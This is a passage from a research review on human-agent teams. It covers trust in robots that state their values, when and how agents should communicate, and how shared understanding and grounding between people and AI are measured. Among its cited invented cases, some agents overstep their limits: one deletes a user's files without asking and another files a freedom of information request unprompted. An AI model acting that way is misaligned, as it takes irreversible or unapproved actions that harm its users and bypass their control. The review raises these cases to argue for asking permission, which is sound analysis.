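An agent can also state its values directly. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance, where it checked three visitors' credentials and used a nonlethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and the social intent it stated. Reliability affected both people's trust in the robot and its perceived trustworthiness, while the abstract reports an effect of stated intent only on perceived trustworthiness.

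In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), 340 online participants did trust a security robot more when it was described as having benevolent rather than self-protective intentions. The effect depended on how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. Intent may matter most when a robot has discretion, because one that needs a guard's permission to act has little chance to follow its own intentions. In both experiments, people judged a robot they would never have to work with, and its stated intentions were not a record of how it behaved.

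A later experiment by Mehrotra's group comes closer to testing whether such statements help people decide when to follow an agent. In it, 160 people estimated the calories in 15 dishes from photographs, with an assistant that was right about 11 of them. Four groups of 40 saw different explanations. The baseline gave the data source, an estimate and an answer. The other three opened with a principle, such as "I think it is important to be honest", and added matching information: the assistant's confidence for honesty, how it reached its answer for transparency, and possible bias in its data for fairness.

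The researchers counted trust as appropriate only if the person correctly judged who was better at the dish, themselves or the assistant, and chose that one's answer. If the person trusted the assistant and followed it when their own guess was closer, the researchers called it over-trust. If the person said one was better but chose the other's answer, they called it inconsistency.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistency |
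|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42% | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Honesty | 43% | 5% | 16% | 35% |
| Transparency | 41% | 7% | 15% | 37% |
| Fairness | 55% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

Only the fairness explanations significantly improved appropriate trust, mostly by making people's choices match their stated beliefs and to a lesser extent by reducing under-trust. Over-trust was slightly higher, but not significantly. Mentioning bias apparently led people to side with the assistant, which was usually right, without helping them notice when it was wrong.

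The honesty explanations raised the trust people felt but did not change appropriate trust. In the researchers' statistical model, the honesty group's trust was about 3 points higher than the baseline on a 100-point scale after the assistant gave a right answer, and about 8 points higher after a wrong one. The honesty explanations were more than twice as long as the baseline ones and contained extra information, so the higher trust may not be due to their emphasis on honesty.

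### Moral decisions and trust after a breach

Any agent that helps to ration care makes moral decisions, as does a robot that may fire on visitors. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) gave healthcare professionals a simulated triage task with too few resources to follow every medical guideline. They compared three ways of dividing the work between the professionals and the agent, which differed in how much autonomy the agent had. The agent also explained its reasoning.

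The professionals felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could see the consequences of a decision soon after it was made. When the consequences came much later, they felt less in control and less responsible. They later called the agent's explanations of its moral reasons useful, but they made little use of them during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the agent too much.

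In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied how trust changes when an agent does something people consider wrong. Forty teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, carried out three missions. In each mission the teammate acted either ethically or unethically, then apologised or denied wrongdoing. Unethical acts lowered trust in the teammate and in the whole team, and neither the apology nor the denial restored it.

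The unethical teammates did not lower the team's score, so people were not just reacting to worse results. The matched drone had the opposite problem, with fine values but poor results. Trust may also recover more easily from ordinary errors than from unethical acts. In the calorie experiment, trust dropped when the assistant was wrong but mostly came back after its next right answer. A right answer is some evidence that the assistant can do the job, but good results after an unethical act are no evidence that the agent won't act unethically again.

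### Trust without reliability

One objection to value statements is that an agent can easily make them even when it is unreliable. The matched drone could begin every report by saying that it puts the crew's safety first, even though its sensor is broken. The honesty result gives this objection some support, since people felt more trust but were no better at judging when to trust the agent.

Seeing the agent fail may not fully correct this. Manor, Parush and Erel report in *Trust Interplay* that a robot's performance influenced cognitive trust, which concerns its competence, but not affective trust, which is emotional. If that holds for drones, the coordinator could learn that the matched drone reads stairwells badly and still feel that it is on her side. In an emergency, people may follow a robot even if values are never mentioned. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that people trusted a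 robot in a realistic emergency scenario after it had already made mistakes, possibly because they saw it as an authority figure.

The best argument that communicating an agent's values builds trust is that knowing those values helps people predict the agent. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) describes one kind of trust that depends mainly on predictability and another that develops more slowly and requires understanding the other party's desires and intentions. A statement of values could contribute to both kinds of trust.

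This reply works very well for the accurate drone. Suppose it reports, "70% likely to be clear. I recommend the near stairwell because I count a blocked route as only half as bad as you do." The coordinator can apply her own figures and take the far stairs, which removes all 20 of the drone's mistakes. The statement is valuable because their priorities differ. It also has to be specific, since she could not have worked out from "I care about your crew" which recommendations to ignore.

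Such a statement does not help the matched drone, because its error is in the estimate, so it needs to report the fault instead. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) compared a friendly robot that emphasised its limitations with a capable one that emphasised its intentions, and only the limitations made people more willing to help. Willingness to help a robot is different from knowing when to follow it, but the result suggests that admitting a weakness need not put people off.

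An agent should not always adopt its partner's values, even if this would win her trust. Bhat's group notes that a person's own priorities may not be the best ones for the task. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose that an agent should put shared goals, such as the commander's, above its immediate partner's goals when they conflict. If the fire chief wants every floor searched and the coordinator wants her crew out quickly, a drone that follows this rule will sometimes recommend what the coordinator doesn't want, and will have to tell her why. The rule is one of five preliminary criteria for what Chiou and Lee call responsivity, the ability to anticipate needs and respond usefully. They think long-term trust requires responsivity as well as good information.

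## When to speak, how much to say and by what channel

A drone searching 30 rooms could announce each room when it enters and again when it leaves, which adds up to 60 messages in a full 12-minute search. If the coordinator needs five seconds to take in each message, she spends five of the 12 minutes listening to the drone. She sent it so that nobody would have to watch those rooms, but with this many reports she would still be doing much of the watching herself. A silent drone would be no better if its smoke sensor failed in the fourth room, because she wouldn't know about the failure.

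### Weighing a message against an interruption

A message sent during a task is worthwhile if

chance that the person acts differently × gain if she does > cost of interrupting her.

The benefit of speaking and the harm of interrupting need to be measured in the same unit, here minutes of delay to the rescue. In these invented cases, an interruption delays the rescue by half a minute if the coordinator is directing crews and by a tenth of a minute during a lull.

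| Message | Chance that she acts differently | Time saved if she does | Expected gain | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Room 12 searched, nobody found" | 2% | 1 minute | 0.02 minutes | Leave it in the log |
| "Battery at 35%" | 10% | 3 minutes | 0.30 minutes | In a lull |
| "Near stairwell 88% likely to be clear, down from 95%" | 0% | None | 0 | Leave it in the log |
| "Near stairwell 80% likely to be clear, down from 95%" | 90% | 1.2 minutes | 1.08 minutes | At once |

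The stairwell messages use the travel times from earlier, with a break-even point of about 83%. At 88%, the near stairwell takes 8.3 minutes on average and still beats the ten-minute route, so the news changes nothing. At 80% it takes 11.2 minutes, and switching saves 1.2. (The other 10% is the chance that she misses the message.)

Whether a message is worth sending can depend on what the recipient is doing. If the coordinator is guiding a crew out of a collapsing corridor and an interruption would delay them by two minutes, the drone should hold back even the 80% message, or send it directly to the crew at the stairs.

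The rule is hard to apply because the drone has to estimate what the coordinator would do without the message and how busy she is. The rule also undervalues messages that only improve her understanding of the situation. The fall to 88% doesn't change her decision, but knowing about it may help her react faster when the figure reaches 80%.

### Planners that choose between acting and talking

Two research groups have built this kind of weighing into a robot's planning software. Both use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the planner can't directly observe part of the situation, in this case the person's state of mind. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state of mind and updates it after each action the person takes.

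In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They could turn it either way, but one way was better because the robot's camera would then face the door. The person didn't know this. If the two tried to turn it in opposite directions, the table didn't move.

The planner estimates the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that she switches to the robot's direction after a disagreement. In the researchers' simulation, the better direction is worth 20 points and the other 15, and each step of delay multiplies the points by 0.9. In a simplified version, where the robot insists once and then gives in, giving in now is worth 15 points and insisting is worth

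0.9 × [20α + 15(1 − α)] = 13.5 + 4.5α.

Insisting is better if α is above one third. The robot should therefore hold out against a flexible partner and follow a stubborn one.

The robot can also speak. One version of the planner can give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and separately estimates how likely the person is to obey commands. Another version can describe the robot's own state by saying "I think I know the best way of doing the task." Nikolaidis and colleagues expect this statement to make people more adaptable, so the robot should use it when its estimate of the person's adaptability, α, is low and otherwise just turn the table. But talking uses up a step. In the simplified version, speaking and then insisting is worth 0.81 × (15 + 5α), where α is now the adaptability after the statement. That beats giving in only if the statement raises α above about 70%.

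The researchers tested the planner online with 151 people who had preferred the worse direction. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched the result on video. Two follow-up studies, with 52 people each, tried other wordings.

| What the robot could do besides turning the table | People who switched to its direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
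| Say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Say "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| Give a command | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than silence or the "I think" statement, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. Removing "I think" from the statement made no significant difference. Giving the camera as a reason made a significant difference (*p* = 0.024), but the researchers compared the new participants with the group from the first study instead of assigning people to groups afresh.

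People trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. The researchers could not show the same for the robot that said "I think I know", and some participants doubted it, including one who wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". The camera explanation gave people a fact instead of claiming that the robot knew better. Nikolaidis and colleagues point to a similar result in driving, where people drove poorly when the car announced that it was braking but improved when it announced an obstacle ahead.

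The robot was always right about the table, so everyone who obeyed it did well. If it had been wrong, 100% obedience would have been the worst of the reported results. A command gives the person nothing to check, but a coordinator who hears "the fire door is shut" can compare that with what her crews have told her.

In this planner's simulation, the only price of speech is the delay. Unhelkar, Li and Shah, in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, also put a price on the person's attention. Their system, CommPlan, plans a robot's movements and messages together and makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds. The robot can announce what it is about to do, ask where the person is going, or ask her to work at a particular place. A message costs one point, but if *t* seconds have passed since the last message and *t* is less than three, it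 costs

15^(1 − *t*/3) points.

With CommPlan, the robot speaks when the points a message is expected to save exceed the penalty for sending it. A second message sent straight after the first loses the robot 15 points, and one sent a second and a half later loses it about 4. These penalties come off the same total as the task points, which also falls as time passes and with every collision. To make its announcements reliable, the robot also loses points if it announces an action and then doesn't carry it out.

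In the test, 15 people each made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice at the same workstations. The person and the robot could not use the same station at once. Each person worked with three versions of the robot: one that never spoke, one that followed communication rules hand-written by the researchers, and one that used CommPlan.

| Version | Task score (closer to zero is better) | Time in seconds | Messages from the robot |
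|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan's score was significantly better than either of the others. The differences in time (*p* = 0.11) and in people's ratings were not significant.

In this experiment, the robot with hand-written rules spoke less often than the one with CommPlan. It doesn't fit very well with the description given by Shen Li, one of the researchers, who said in MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette* that many hand-written policies resemble a colleague who pesters people with messages all day. The robot's messages seem to have been less useful, but differences in how the robots planned their movements may also explain CommPlan's gain. The robot with hand-written rules planned its movements as if it could not speak, and messages were then added to that plan. CommPlan could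 take its own messages into account when planning movements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better timing.

The method also takes a lot of preparation. The researchers learned how people move around the kitchen from 12 recorded runs by three people, but had to specify by hand how people respond to messages. For example, they assumed that a person answers a question 90% of the time. They also found that the costs became harder to set as the robot had more messages to choose from, and that CommPlan sometimes repeated messages.

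### Sending less under time pressure

Many messages between agents are unnecessary. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues trained simulated cars to cross a junction without seeing one another, so they had to send messages to avoid crashing. On the easier junction, the cars succeeded 99.3% of the time when they sent messages constantly and 98.3% when they did so about 28% of the time. When sending fewer messages, they tended to announce themselves on arrival and then send messages only at key points.

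The researchers then had people drive one of the cars and varied how often the others sent messages. People had the lowest mental load and the team did best when messages were reduced to a suitable rate. Karten and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of human teams in which communication quality was much more strongly related to performance than frequency was.

When an agent doesn't have time to say everything worth saying, it can leave things out or compress them. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie give the example of a software navigator that shows a human driver the exact position and order of every point to visit. When new points arrive too fast for the driver to keep up, the navigator switches to showing where the points are densest and the exact position of the next one. The drone could similarly report "floor three half done, east wing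 next" instead of listing rooms.

Scali and Macredie had not tested the idea when they published it. They note that the compressed picture will only add to the confusion unless the driver has practised with both kinds of picture and notices when the navigator switches.

### Explaining before and after the task

The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller argues that people can't be made aware of everything an agent perceives, does and reasons in a complex situation. He proposes spreading transparency over time by moving much of the explanation into training and planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards. Sometimes there is little choice, because jamming can cut off a military drone, and a spacecraft may be so far away that a question and its answer take hours. People still direct such machines, but mostly when they design them and plan the mission.

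In the building search, the coordinator could learn in training that "amber" means the drone is searching by heat alone and can't detect anyone behind a closed door. She and the drone's operators could also agree on which rooms it may skip when its battery runs low. During the fire, the word "amber" then replaces a 20-second explanation. Afterwards, she can check the flight log to find out why the drone skipped room 14.

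Approving an agent's plan beforehand doesn't prevent surprises during the task. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software agent that buys supplies for a business. The user approves its sound plan to compare prices at several shops, but then an item is out of stock, or the cheapest shop can't deliver until next month.

Prior agreement still helps here, because the agent can stay quiet while it follows the plan and speak up when it doesn't. But this works only if the agent recognises that the departure matters. In another of their examples, an agent that can't get data from a website starts to file a freedom of information request instead. The agent may see this as just another way to finish the job, but the user would certainly want to hear about it first.

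Trained people can also fail to use what they know when they need it, a problem called inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found in pilots. A coordinator who learned in the spring what limit "amber" stands for may not think of it during a fire in November, so the display could state the limit beside the word.

### Channels and initiative

The cost of a message depends on its channel as well as its content. The drone has at least four:

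| Channel | Demand on the coordinator's attention | What can go wrong | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Small, whenever she looks | She may not look | Progress, battery, current mode |
| Speech | Immediate, and it competes with the radio | She may miss it, and it leaves no trace | A failing sensor, a change of route |
| Motion | Almost none for someone already watching | It shows little beyond the next move | Warning a firefighter in the corridor |
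| Text log | None until she opens it | She reads it too late | Reasons, room-by-room results |

Nikolaidis and colleagues note that words can carry more complex ideas than touch but take more effort to produce and understand. In one study they cite, pairs of people communicated more efficiently by touch only after practising the task with words. A team might therefore talk more in training and later use signals that take less effort. Bansal and colleagues cite a related theory that people can pass on facts through slow channels but need a live exchange to reach agreement. By that reasoning, the drone can log its room count, but a change in its priorities calls for a conversation.

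The team also has to decide who starts an exchange. Holder and colleagues report that researchers regard achieving a natural rhythm of pushing and pulling information as one of the main challenges of human-agent teaming. An agent that pushes information may interrupt at a bad time. Letting the person pull it by asking means she can choose the moment, but like the Bangalore pilot, she won't check for a problem she doesn't suspect.

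Agreed checkpoints are a compromise. If the drone reports at the end of each floor, the coordinator can prepare for the report, but won't hear about anything that happens just after a checkpoint until the next one. It makes sense for the drone to report sensor faults at once, floor results at checkpoints, and reasons on request.

### A language-model robot with four levels of initiative

Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared four levels of robot initiative in a cooking game. Each of 16 people played with all four versions of a simulated robot in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen, for 192 one-minute trials in all. The inactive version never spoke, and the passive version spoke only when asked. The active version also suggested strategy about every 20 seconds, and the superactive version gave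 instructions for every step.

In the easy kitchen, teams did best with the passive robot. In the medium kitchen, they did better with the superactive robot than with the passive one. In the hard kitchen, the two more talkative robots, active and superactive, beat the other two, and the active one did best. Some players complained that in the hard kitchen they were smarter than the robot, and its frequent suggestions gave them more to think about and correct.

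The size of these effects is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give the passive robot's average score in the easy kitchen as 83.6 in one place and "close to 40" in another. The higher figure fits better, because the passive robot scored best there and so can't have scored below the average for all four robots, which was 53.6. The scores are also coarse, since one correct soup earned 53 points. A typical team served about one soup in the easy kitchen and scored about half a soup's worth of points in the others (30.6 and 27.3).

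A more serious problem is that the game paused while the player and the robot discussed strategy. The score therefore left out much of the time they spent talking, which is the main drawback of talking in a real emergency. If the game had kept running, the active robots might have lost some of their advantage in the harder kitchens.

Players sometimes preferred a robot that helped them less. In the easy kitchen, more than half preferred the inactive robot, though it scored lowest there. In another comparison, the superactive robot's teams scored almost twice as much as the passive robot's, yet 56% of players preferred the passive robot and nobody chose the superactive one. Ratings of trust and intelligence rose as the robot became more talkative, so a designer who asked only about trust would have picked the robot that people least wanted to work with.

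Despite the title, no robot in the study adapted its level during play. Liu and colleagues propose that robots adapt by giving frequent guidance only when the task is too hard for the person but not for the model. Their robot ran on GPT-4o. A current model could handle harder kitchens, so frequent guidance would help on more tasks. The rule still requires the agent to judge its own ability, and an agent that overrates itself will give frequent guidance on tasks that are too hard for it, where its guidance is least useful.

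### Software agents that work for hours

A drone search is over in twelve minutes. A software agent may work through a programming job or a literature review for an afternoon while its user does something else. Bansal and colleagues identify twelve communication challenges for such agents, based on the literature and their own experience of building them:

| Direction | Questions to settle |
|---|---|
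| Agent to user | What can the agent do? What is it about to do? What is it doing now? Did it cause side effects? Did it achieve the goal? |
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? Which preferences should it respect? What should it do differently next time? |
| Both | How can the user verify the agent's behaviour? How can the agent behave consistently? How much detail is enough? Which past interactions should it take into account? |

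Two of their invented cases show opposite mistakes. In one, an agent deletes files nobody has opened for a while to clear storage space, without asking the user, who loses important project documents. In the other, an agent that manages social media posts reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of updates and overlooks one about a post the agent has moved to coincide with a sensitive event, and the post causes a backlash.

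Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents ask permission before actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps go ahead with the rest. The decision rule supports the same policy. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 2% chance of being unwanted, and each request for approval takes two minutes of the user's time. Asking every time would take more than six and a half hours. If an unwanted edit takes five minutes to undo, skipping the request loses an average of 0.1 minutes, so the agent should make the edit and log it. If an unwanted deletion destroys ten hours of work, skipping the request loses an average of 12 minutes, so the agent should ask.

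An agent can also ask fewer questions by remembering the user's answers. A user who has explained what tone she wants in follow-up emails shouldn't have to explain it again for each one. When the work is finished, the agent can summarise the important changes it made and let the user look up the details. Even with a good summary, though, checking a 100-page report will take her a long time.

Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026) offer 24 broader guidelines in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. Some concern the agent's messages, which should be straightforward and focused on action, cite sources, indicate uncertainty, and keep the team aware of what the agent is doing. Others are for the designer, who should choose a medium that suits the team, or for the organisation, which should audit its teams periodically.

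The researchers condensed the findings of a workshop with 15 experts and 481 recommendations from 93 papers into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts assessed these against invented stories of collaborations going wrong, and the researchers then reduced the list to 24. The experts found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work, but some doubted that they suited a travel or health assistant, where it is less clear who is on the team. This is reasonable evidence that the guidelines make sense to specialists, but no study has shown that teams work better by following them.

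The experts also disagreed that more explanation is always better. One said in the workshop that nobody wants an explanation for every click. Others warned that step-by-step explanations could make people rely on the agent too much, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in the guideline on checking an agent's output.

In the 2026 plan-repair study by He, Kim and colleagues, people checked results less carefully as they tired. If that happens within a single session, an agent that asks for approval all afternoon may get its least careful answers near the end, when it is about to publish a report or delete old files. Its designers could keep the user more attentive for those steps by having the agent ask less often beforehand.

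## Shared understanding, how it is measured and how it fades

The drone has logged that rubble blocks the near stairwell, and the coordinator can open the log at any time. If she hasn't read it, she and the drone share that information but not an understanding of the building, and she may still send a crew that way.

A shared mental model consists of compatible pictures of goals, procedures and equipment, and of who does what and who is good at what. Common ground also requires the parties to know that their pictures match. Suppose the drone has mapped the rubble and a firefighter has told the coordinator about it, but the coordinator and the drone haven't communicated about it. Their pictures match, but she can't tell that the drone already has the rubble on its map, so she sends it a warning. Once the drone confirms the warning, the rubble is common ground.

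A team can agree on a decision without either of these. The coordinator may choose the far stairs because of the rubble, while the drone chooses them because its map shows heat in the near corridor. When the corridor cools, the drone turns towards the near stairs and surprises her.

### Similar, accurate and complementary pictures

Two members can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose the safest stairwell is A, followed by B, C and D. In one team, the coordinator and the drone rely on the same outdated floor plan and both rank the stairwells B, A, D, C. In another, the drone uses that plan but the coordinator knows the building and ranks them correctly. The first team scores 1 for similarity, the maximum, and the second scores only 0.33 on the rank correlation from the Scout Exploration Game.

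Both members of the first team score 0.33 against the true order, while the coordinator in the second scores 1. The second team is in a better position, because one member is right and the mismatch may lead her to check the plan. A researcher who measured only similarity would prefer the first team. The dissertation *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* treats correctness as a separate variable from how complete the members' models of the team are.

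Team members also do not need identical knowledge. If two drones have each searched 15 rooms of a 30-room building, their maps are more useful when they cover different rooms than when they are identical, provided each drone can find out which rooms the other has covered. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that a team depends on differences in expertise and on knowing who knows what. Chakraborti and colleagues also advise against synchronising every piece of information, because people can take in only so much.

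### The agent's side of a shared model

Researchers have to infer a human coordinator's mental model from what she says and does. They can inspect what an agent stores about the task and its teammates, and check whether its actions are compatible with its teammates' actions. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" for agents in this operational sense, without assuming human-like comprehension.

Neither check is enough alone. The drone may have a record that a crew is on the near stairs and fly into them anyway, because its route planner never uses that record. Or it may avoid the crew by luck on one floor and obstruct them on the next.

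*A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposed a way for agents to store and use such models. Gervits, Scheutz and colleagues later built robots with shared mental models and reported in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020) that human-robot teams performed better when the robots had these models. This improvement doesn't by itself show that the people understood the robots better, since the robots may just have coordinated their own work more efficiently.

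In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) propose that an agent keep three models. The Me model holds what the agent takes to be true, the They model holds what its teammate probably takes to be true, and the We model holds what the agent takes to be common ground.

Wray and colleagues illustrate the need with an air-defence case. An agent plans to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one by sight, but the operator orders a patrol instead. The operator may not have noticed the unknown aircraft, in which case the agent should point it out. Or the operator may know that another unit is about to deal with it, in which case the agent should drop the task. Or the new tactics may be to ignore aircraft that aren't heading for friendly forces, in which case somebody should update the agent's rules. An agent with no model of the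 operator would detect only that the order conflicts with its plan. Wray and colleagues present the three models as a hypothesis, with no experiment to show that they help.

### Four ways to measure it

| Measure | In the building search | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes during a paused task | An instructor stops a drill, blanks the screen and asks the coordinator which rooms remain | Captures her belief at that moment and has a right answer | Interrupts the work and hints at what to watch next |
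| Comparison of ratings or rankings | She ranks the drone's priorities, and a researcher compares her list with the drone's | Gives one score that is easy to compare across teams | Two wrong lists can match |
| Prediction of the partner's next action | She names the room the drone will enter next | Tests knowledge she can use | She may be right for the wrong reason |
| Repair moves in dialogue | A researcher counts questions and corrections on the radio | Needs no interruption | Silence can mean understanding or an unnoticed mistake |

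Pausing a drill to question the coordinator suits mixed teams fairly well, because a researcher can read the drone's stored state at the same moment and compare it with the coordinator's answer and with actual conditions in the building. The method is limited to drills, because a real fire can't be paused.

Pathfinder is a common method based on ratings. Each member rates how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as "smoke" and "sensor failure", and software turns the ratings into a network of the strongest links. The C score measures the overlap between two networks' links on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes a defence simulation in which student teams with more similar networks made fewer errors and better anticipated what teammates needed to know. It also describes research on human-agent teams that revealed little about their shared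 thinking because there was no way to assess the agents' mental models. A language model could fill in the ratings, but they might be only weakly related to how it acts.

Predictions are most informative about a person's understanding when the task is not routine. If the drone turns clockwise at nine landings out of ten, a coordinator who always answers "clockwise" scores 90% without knowing why it sometimes turns the other way. Researchers would learn more by asking her about a landing where it turns counterclockwise.

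In the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) add interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales and drawing to the list. They warn that results are hard to compare because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is. They also mention that a programmer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files on a project's "ignore" list may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. An overall score could easily hide this mistaken belief.

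Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sorted such mismatches by type instead of giving each team one score. They studied 20 pairs of people, with no agents, in a video game. One partner had written descriptions of the targets but poor visibility, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. Software based on a language model tracked what each partner appeared to believe and flagged four types of mismatch:

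- a contradiction, where the partners believe opposite things
- an omission, where one partner lacks something the other believes
- a false belief, which the facts contradict
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or contradicts

The study found 1,447 mismatches over four eight-minute levels, or about one every 27 seconds for each pair. Most were omissions. The game gave the partners different information on purpose, and an omission is harmless if the partner who lacks a fact can do without it or ask for it in time. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz accept that teams may be able to tolerate omissions when members can share knowledge on demand. Anyone interpreting a count of mismatches therefore has to judge which ones matter.

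Pairs that averaged more mismatches on the first three levels also tended to have more on the fourth (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers caution that this may only mean some pairs had more mismatches throughout.

### Grounding in conversation

People build common ground through grounding, the work of checking, acknowledging and repairing understanding during a conversation. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is based on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's account of this process. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by saying "OK" or by moving on to a relevant next step. A listener who is unsure asks for clarification, and if either person notices a misunderstanding, they repair it.

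People clarify what they mean only until they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. "Somewhere on floor three" is good enough for a progress report, but not for a crew about to cut through a wall. People also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask about it, because working out a perfect one would take longer. The name they use for something gets shorter as they settle on it, so "the stairwell by the loading dock with the broken door" becomes "dock stairs".

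Language models did much less grounding than people in a study by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. The table shows the share of messages with each act in two of the collections:

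| Act | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 as supporter | Human teachers | GPT-3.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgement and nothing else | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Request for clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. (A simple average of the rates they print for all three collections is about 73%.) The gap varied a lot, and in the lessons the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. But it rarely used grounding acts at the same points in the conversation as people did.

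Training on human or simulated preferences seems to be part of the cause. As a smaller open model was trained this way, its grounding matched people's less and less. In the preference data used, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. When GPT-3.5 was told to ask more questions, follow-up questions rose to 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for people. Its requests for clarification still didn't come where people made theirs, and extra questions would not help a team if they came at random.

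*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) analyzed logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

These ratios compare users with assistants, who have different jobs, so they are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. In another collection, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. Other differences remained when these human assistants were compared with the models. Users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants did. Human assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 5% of turns, while the models did so in 45%. This comparison is also rough, because the collections covered different tasks.

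The models in the logs also acknowledged requests more often than people did, which can give a false impression of understanding. The earlier study found too few acknowledgements, but it counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. Misunderstandings tended to cluster. The chance that a message addressed a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the previous message had also addressed one.

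### The common ground benchmark

A model can produce phrases like "I see" and "did you mean the red one?" without using its partner's replies. The benchmark that Poelitz and colleagues published in February 2026 therefore uses a task that a pair can complete only by coordinating.

In each puzzle, a Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to build it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them alike. They communicated only by typing. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1. Half the people played the Helper and half played the Worker. For half the people in each role, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board after each reported move. The same pieces came up in every puzzle, so pairs could settle on short names for them.

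Pairs matched the target significantly more often when the Helper could see the board (*p* < 0.001). Their accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without that view. Human Helpers used fewer words as they went along, but only when they could see the board.

In older experiments, pairs of people talked more when they lost sight of each other's work, which partly made up for the loss. Here, pairs wrote about the same amount with and without the shared view (*p* = 0.65), and made fewer clarifications and repairs without it. Exchanges in the logs may explain why. When one person asked the model "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. Another person told it to turn a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Some started using identification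 numbers from its software, such as "ID16", while the model kept repeating its long descriptions.

The pairs that made the most errors made the fewest repairs, which is a strong reason not to use the number of repairs as a measure by itself. The pairs also decided for themselves when a puzzle was finished, so they could agree on a wrong pattern.

With ten people in each combination of role and view, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. It also had no human pairs doing the same version of the task. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so its particular failures may not recur, but the test can be reused.

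### Mutual theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends. Researchers call it mutual when a person and an agent each make such inferences about the other. The agent's inferences are again stored guesses that affect its actions.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated kitchen where a person and an agent based on GPT-4o mini made burgers together. At regular intervals, one part of the agent's software, which the researchers could switch off, wrote a short summary of the person's habits, such as a tendency to prepare bread first. The agent used this summary to choose its own jobs.

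Each person played three games with the inference on and three with it off, without being told which was which. The researchers also assigned people to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. They analysed 68 of the 80 participants, after removing those with missing data or passive play. The table shows the average of each person's best score:

| Who could send messages | Inference off | Inference on |
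|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

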